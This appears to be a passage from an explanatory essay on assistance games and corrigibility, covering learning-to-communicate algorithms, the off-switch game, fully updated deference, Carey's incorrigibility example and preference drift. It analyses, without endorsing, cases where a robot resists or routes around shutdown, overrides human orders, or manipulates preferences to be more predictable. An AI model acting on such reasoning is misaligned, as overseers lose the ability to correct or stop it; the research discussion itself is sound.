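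### How the pair learn a code

The paper gives both players efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The human's algorithm uses an imaginary planner who chooses rules for both players, and she follows the human half of the plan. The assistant runs a separate learning process for each of the human's possible actions. In the breakfast example, one process learns from the rewards what to put in a bowl, and the other what to put on a plate.

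Whenever the planner changes its plan, the assistant has to learn a new code. The human therefore uses a planner that changes its plan only about √T times in T rounds. Relearning after S changes loses about √(T · S) in total reward, which is T^(3/4) when S = √T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average loss per round is about 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.03 over a million.

The players can do better if they use a shared random string to agree in advance on how sequences of her actions will stand for rules for the assistant. When the plan changes, she spells out the new rule, and the assistant follows it without experimenting. In the breakfast example, the assistant has four possible rules, so she can name one by choosing between a bowl and a plate on two mornings. Her dish may be wrong for the food on those mornings, because she is using it only as a message. The regret then grows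 like √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss per round falls to about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, but the paper leaves open whether the players could achieve it without agreeing on anything beforehand.

These guarantees require the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which is unrealistic for someone setting out breakfast. The assistant's part is more practical because it requires information only about the assistant's own options, the human's actions and the resulting rewards.

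### Why the benchmark is 63%

The number of pairs of rules grows exponentially with the size of the game. The breakfast game has only 16, but a game with ten objectives, five human actions and ten responses has almost a trillion. The paper proves that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e in every game. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

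The proof uses maximum coverage, a known hard problem in which one has to choose k sets that together contain as many items as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, the items are objectives, and each set is a response that satisfies the objectives in it. The human has k actions, which only send messages. The assistant can have only one response to each action, so choosing its rule means choosing k sets.

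Suppose there are six objectives and she has two messages. Response A satisfies objectives 1 to 3, B satisfies 4 to 6, and C satisfies 2 to 5. A simple method starts with C, because it satisfies the most objectives, and then adds A or B, for a total of five. The best choice is A and B, which satisfy all six.

In general, each step of this method closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The method therefore achieves at least 63% of the best total, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard. The paper's algorithm for assistance games is more complicated, but it also relies on each additional response adding less than the one before.

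A benchmark of 63% can be very low. In the breakfast game, it is 50.6 over 100 mornings, and a robot that ignored the dish and always served porridge would get 50 if she always set out a bowl. The guarantee alone therefore hardly requires the robot to learn anything from her. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, and in such a small game a computer could check all 16 pairs.

The guarantee also fails if the objectives can depend on how the players have behaved. With three objectives and two messages, an opponent who knows the players' habits can limit them to an average of 1/2, although some fixed code would have earned at least 2/3 on the same objectives. The players would average at least 1/6 less per round than that code, however long they played. People don't choose their wishes to confuse an assistant, but help can change what they want, as in Patel and Chernova's omelette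 example.

### Whether the robot can see what changes

The age of the food also changes from round to round for the canteen robot. But the robot can see the age, and the cook's rule for dealing with it stays the same, so the robot needs her less and less. The breakfast robot can learn a lasting code too, but the code only lets it interpret the dish. It can't see what the person wants that morning, so even after a million mornings, her choice of dish still carries 1 bit of information and still raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.8.

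Suppose the robot can also see the weather, which correctly predicts her wish with probability q. If the food always came in a bowl, a robot that relied only on the weather would earn q on average. But she could set out a bowl when she wants what the weather suggests and a plate when she wants the other food. A robot that watched her would then earn q + 0.6(1 − q) on average. Watching her therefore adds 0.6(1 − q), which is 0.3 if the weather is no help, 0.06 if it is right 90% of the time, and nothing if it is always right.

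In the paper's game, she acts in every round, so the assistant never has to decide whether to act in her place. If the breakfast robot could set out the dish itself, and her reward fell by 0.1 each time she did it herself, the robot should take over if the weather predicted correctly more than about 83% of the time. If the weather was a less reliable predictor, the robot should leave the dish to her every morning, no matter how many breakfasts they had made together.

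## Whether the reason to leave choices to the human runs out

The breakfast robot always has something to learn, because the person wants something new each morning. In most of the other games the objective never changes, so a robot that keeps watching the person will eventually know enough to stop watching. Whether stopping does harm depends on what the robot has got wrong by then.

### When another look stops being worthwhile

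In the version of the drinks example where the person picks her preferred drink 90% of the time, the robot starts with odds of 7 to 3 that she prefers tea. Each cup of tea she makes herself multiplies those odds by 9. After five in a row, the robot puts the chance that she prefers coffee at about 1 in 138,000. If it makes tea for the next 10,000 mornings, the expected loss of reward is about 0.07 in total. Letting her choose once more would reduce her reward by 0.4, so the robot should never hand the choice back.

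A longer future delays this point only slightly, because each further cup of tea makes the robot nine times surer. The veto in the off-switch game also becomes worthless once the robot is certain that its plan isn't bad. Agents that learn from a mentor ask less and less often.

Observation usually stops before the robot is certain what the human wants. One reason, Hadfield-Menell told Filan, is that working out what you want takes time and mental effort. Even the best pair of policies for the human and the robot may therefore leave part of the human's objective unknown, because the effort of working it out would outweigh the benefit of the robot's improved help.

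### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that making a machine uncertain about the objective will not keep it correctable. The page *updated deference* sets out this argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is unsure of the objective may prefer being switched off to acting on a guess, but it can also stay on, learn the objective by watching people, and then act.

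Suppose a robot considers three objectives equally likely, and no plan is good for more than one of them. The right plan is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If people switch the robot off, they will achieve a value of 0.6 by themselves.

| What the robot does | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 0.33 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.60 |
| Stays on, learns the objective, then acts | 1, minus the cost of learning |

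The robot prefers staying on to being switched off, and being switched off to guessing. It can work this out before it has learned anything, so it already has a reason to resist the switch. If the true objective is a fourth one that the robot has ruled out, staying on may be worth nothing to people, but the robot will still expect it to be worth almost 1.

Making the robot's uncertainty permanent doesn't give it a lasting reason to defer. The robot gains nothing by deferring if human behaviour reveals nothing about the objective, and if the behaviour does reveal something, the robot can learn from it and then stop deferring. If no observation could remove the remaining uncertainty, the robot acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible, as the apprentice does in the office-supplies game.

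In an exchange that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch, replied that a robot becomes certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave every better one a probability of zero. With a broad prior, he said, the robot would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if it ended up with an objective that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the robot. Hadfield-Menell likewise told Filan that nobody needs an off switch if the inference is set up correctly and the uncertainty has truly gone.

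Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop exploring once more evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. By then, the average of the objectives it still considers possible may be far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the key question is whether the robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

That seems right, but a broad prior isn't enough, because the robot also needs a correct account of how people choose. In the earlier example of the coffee tin on a high shelf, a robot that ignores the shelf will become more certain with every cup of tea that she prefers tea, even though its prior allowed for coffee. Russell's 99.9% also measures how much people lose, which the designers can't determine from the robot's model. Hong and Bhatia proved that even a nearly correct model of a person may not be good enough.

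### Overriding a person who makes mistakes

There is still a good case for letting a robot disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyse a repeated game in which a human orders an action each round and the robot, which learns the objective from her orders, either obeys or does something else. They prove that the best robot, which acts on the mean of its belief about the objective, does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if she never makes a mistake.

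If she orders the wrong drink 10% of the time, an obedient robot earns an average of 0.9 a morning. A robot that has learned her taste earns 1 and overrides one order in ten. If she is wrong 30% of the time, learning her taste eventually gains three times as much but takes longer. Starting from even odds, the robot needs her orders for one drink to lead by three to be 99% sure of her taste at the 10% error rate, and by six at the 30% rate. As the robot learns, the share of orders it follows falls toward the share that are right.

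This all assumes the robot's list of things the human might care about is complete. In simulations with ten options per round, Milli and colleagues hid some of the features that determined the reward from the robot. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and with enough features missing it did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more, and it still did better than the always-obedient robot. They therefore suggest that designers who are unsure which features matter should include too many rather than too few.

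A sensible order can look like a mistake if the robot's model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the model includes only taste and price, and she orders decaf, which tastes a little worse than ordinary coffee and costs more. No weights on taste and price make decaf the best choice, so the robot serves ordinary coffee however often she asks for decaf. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether a robot could tell a confused person from one who has information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell said that in at least some cases it can't, because the same behaviour fits both explanations.

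Milli and colleagues also found that a cruder robot can be safer. This robot ignores its prior and acts on the objective that would make the human's orders most probable. It follows her first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimated objective would do so, and misjudging how noisy her orders are doesn't change its actions. The robot can therefore test its model by obeying for the first ten rounds and checking how often an estimate from a single order would have led it to do what she said. If it wouldn't nearly always have done so, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

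### One wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small programming error can remove a robot's reason to leave a choice to the human. In the example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the safe action is worth, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

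In 5% of games, the sign is wrong and θ = 1. Those games lower the average by 2.5, more than she can gain in the others, so she loses on average whatever she does. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, she can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it takes the other action, which brings the average to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it whenever it expects to gain.

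This is a reply to the off-switch result more than to assistance games in general. Under the theorem, a robot with the right belief has a reason to defer, but people want an off switch mostly for cases where the belief is wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program has serious errors.

If the game lasts more than one round, a robot can have a reason to ignore the off switch even when its model is correct. Switching off with 99 rounds left means giving up 99 later plans as well as the current one. In the earlier example, where plans were worth anything from −40 to 60, each later plan is worth 18 on average if the human keeps her veto, so a robot told to switch off after one bad plan would do better to stay on and propose another. Letting her say "not this plan, but stay on" removes most of the conflict,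 because she would then use the switch only if she expected nothing good from the later plans either.

### Errors that nobody sees after the robot takes over

Milli and colleagues' robot receives an order in every round, whether or not it obeys. Once the drinks robot takes over, it gets no orders or other evidence on later mornings, so it loses the chance to discover its mistake.

Suppose she picks her preferred drink only 70% of the time, but the robot assumes 99%. She prefers tea but takes coffee twice in a row, which has a 9% chance. Starting from a prior of 70% for tea, the robot puts the chance that she prefers tea at about 1 in 4,200. It expects to lose 0.24 over the next thousand mornings by always making coffee, which is less than the 0.4 it would lose by letting her choose once more, so it makes coffee. A robot with the right figure would still give tea a probability of 30% and would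 let her choose again. The first robot makes the wrong drink every day and never sees evidence against its belief.

Ten choices in a row would probably have exposed the error. Someone who is right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of picking the wrong drink three or more times in ten, while someone who is right 70% of the time has a 62% chance. The ten mornings would have reduced her reward by 4, which is little compared with the loss from a thousand wrong drinks.

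Such a trial period can't reveal every error. In Carey's example, the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. If its camera can't tell decaf from ordinary coffee, it will correctly predict "coffee" every trial morning, then take over and serve the wrong one. More evidence doesn't always help a robot that is still watching, either. Below the inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe, no single move can change a literal robot's mind.

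### A taste that keeps changing

The discussion so far has assumed that the person's preferences stay fixed. Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan that if preferences can drift, the robot may never finish learning them.

Let her taste now flip between tea and coffee with a probability of 0.05 each day. Making the drink herself reduces her reward by 0.2 and shows the robot her current taste. The robot learns nothing on the days when it makes the drink, and on those days it serves whatever she last chose. That drink has a 5% chance of being wrong on the first day after her choice, 9.5% on the second and 13.55% on the third. (These are less than 5%, 10% and 15% because her taste may flip back.)

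| She chooses | Daily loss from her effort | Daily loss from wrong drinks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Every second day | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Every third day | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Every fourth day | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| Every fifth day | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| Never again | 0 | 0.500 in the long run | 0.500 |

The robot should hand the choice back every third day for as long as the arrangement lasts. If her effort took off 0.4, as in the original example, every fourth day would be best. When flips are rare, the best interval is roughly √(2c/f), where c is the amount her effort takes off and f is the probability of a flip. With a flip probability of 0.01, the interval is about a week. With no flips, the robot never hands the choice back again.

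Change doesn't always make it worthwhile for the robot to watch her choose. Watching once improves the robot's chance of being right by at most 0.5 on the same day, 0.45 on the next, and 10% less each day after that. These gains add up to at most 5, so if choosing reduced her reward by more than 5, she should never have to do it.

Reisinger and Tam (2022), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, study the general problem. A controller loses some reward each time it looks at a changing state, and it can change its action only when it looks. As in the drinks example, it doesn't see the reward when it doesn't look. Reisinger and Tam prove that the controller needs to remember only what it last saw, what it did then, and how long ago that was.

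The simplest case in Reisinger and Tam's paper resembles deciding when to inspect a machine for wear. The controller receives a reward of 1 at each step when its setting matches the machine's state. If the state changes, the new state lasts until the controller changes the setting. The paper gives an explicit formula for the best interval between inspections, which may be infinite. If the state has a 0.95 probability of staying the same at each step, an inspection reduces the reward by 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the formula also gives an inspection every third step.

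### How often people's preferences change

The figure of 0.05 is made up, and there is little real evidence on the rate. The best recent source is *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each person named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events that the researchers could compare, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes may have occurred because people fill in surveys inconsistently.

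Other preferences persist. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) classed 77% of 1,554 preference histories as reinforced, meaning the user kept returning to the same kind of thing. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's higher-level goals can also shift over months, and that most methods of training language models assume these goals stay fixed.

If a person's preferences change after visible events, returning choices to her on a fixed schedule is wasteful. A robot that learns of a new job or a new baby should return some choices soon afterwards, and it needn't do so in months without such events. If there is a 17.5% chance that an event has changed her taste in drinks, letting her choose once, at a loss of 0.2, is worthwhile if the robot will be making the drink for at least two mornings.

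The robot may also cause the change. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. An assistant that learns from such choices is partly learning from its own influence. The researchers asked immediately afterwards, though, so the effect may not last.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds this possibility to the Markov decision process. The person's reward function can change over time, the AI's actions can affect how it changes, and an event that is good by her old standards may be bad by her new ones. According to the paper, existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in this setting. For example, if the drinks robot could make her tastes more settled, so that they flipped with a probability of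 0.01 instead of 0.05, the average loss would fall from 0.115 to about 0.058 a day. A robot rewarded for serving what she currently likes therefore has a reason to make her more predictable, whether or not she would want that.

### Words, ratings and records instead of choices

Handing the choice back to the human is one way for the robot to keep up with her changing taste. The table compares it with other ways, using the same flip probability of 0.05 and assuming that the wrong drink is her only loss when she complains.

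| What the robot learns from | Average daily loss |
|---|---|
| Her choice every third day | 0.115 |
| Complaints about half of the wrong drinks | 0.091 |
| A question every second day, if answering takes off 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Complaints about every wrong drink | 0.050 |

Complaints work best because the human makes them exactly when the robot is wrong. If she complains about fewer than roughly 37% of wrong drinks, though, relying on complaints alone is worse than letting her choose every third day. The robot also has to make a mistake before she can complain, which is acceptable when the mistake is a wrong drink but not when it is irreversible.

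Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. Kate tells her assistant that she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea, and the day after that she has come to prefer coffee. The assistant serves the wrong drink both times without asking, because it has a clear record of what she likes. They prove that under such changes an agent that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, whereas one that updates after each error makes about one mistake per change.

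The proof assumes the agent is sure of its record. An agent that expected tastes to drift would become less sure as the record aged, and would ask again before serving the wrong drink. It would still make some mistakes between questions, but Liang and colleagues' result is mainly a warning about agents that assume tastes stay the same.

Comparisons are another easy substitute. The robot shows her two possible motions and asks which she prefers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the usual model of her answer assumes she weighs every difference between them. If she looks only at the speed and doesn't notice that one motion passes close to a vase, the robot may conclude that she doesn't care about the vase. The paper's method gives each feature in each question its own rationality value, and the robot asks about the features her demonstrations left unclear. But no question helps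 with a feature the robot doesn't represent. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), leaving out relevant features sharply increased the error in the inferred preferences.

Past records require no new effort from the human, but they show what she wanted earlier, which may have changed. Li and colleagues tested how models handle such changes, using simulated users who had talked to an assistant for six months. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. All 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly.

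The bias was small. On average, the models chose the outdated preference in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% expected by chance, and they scored only 2.7 points lower on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. Li and colleagues also kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which lowers all the scores.

In a follow-up test with 200 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when they received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People could often infer the change without being told. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. So the records contained usable evidence that the models didn't use. *PersonaMem-v3*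 reports a similar result for coding agents that could search a user's history. The agents found the evidence but still gave outdated answers 37–40% of the time.

A choice made today doesn't have this problem, because it reflects what she wants now even if she hasn't noticed that anything changed. But it covers only the options in front of her, while a sentence can cover many more.

### Choosing for its own sake

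So far, every reason to hand a choice back to the human has been that her choice gives the robot information it can use later. She may also value making the choice herself. Milli and colleagues' reward depends on the state, the robot's action and her objective, but not on whether she ordered the action or the robot picked it itself. The Minecraft assistant's reward is also the same whoever places the block. The general form of an assistance game allows for such a value, since the reward can depend on the human's own action, but somebody has to write it into the reward.

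A person may also value making the choice herself. Unlike the instrumental reason for leaving choices to her, this one doesn't weaken as the robot learns, so it can change the answer completely. In the drinks example with a fixed taste, a robot that knows the taste should still leave the drink to her every day if choosing is worth more to her than the 0.2 it takes in effort. With a changing taste, it's enough for choosing to be worth more than 0.15, because the information from her choice is worth the other 0.05.

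People in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study reported a loss of control, which is some evidence that they care about making the choice themselves. But at least one complaint about the fully autonomous version was that it picked the wrong bite, so the problem there was again that the robot lacked information about what the person wanted. An experiment in which the robot always picked the right bite would show whether people still mind losing control when the robot has that information.

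If she does value choosing and the designers leave that out of the robot's model of her preferences, it becomes a missing feature of the kind Milli and colleagues warn about. For example, she might insist on making her own tea, and the robot, which knows exactly how she likes it, would treat her insistence as a mistake.
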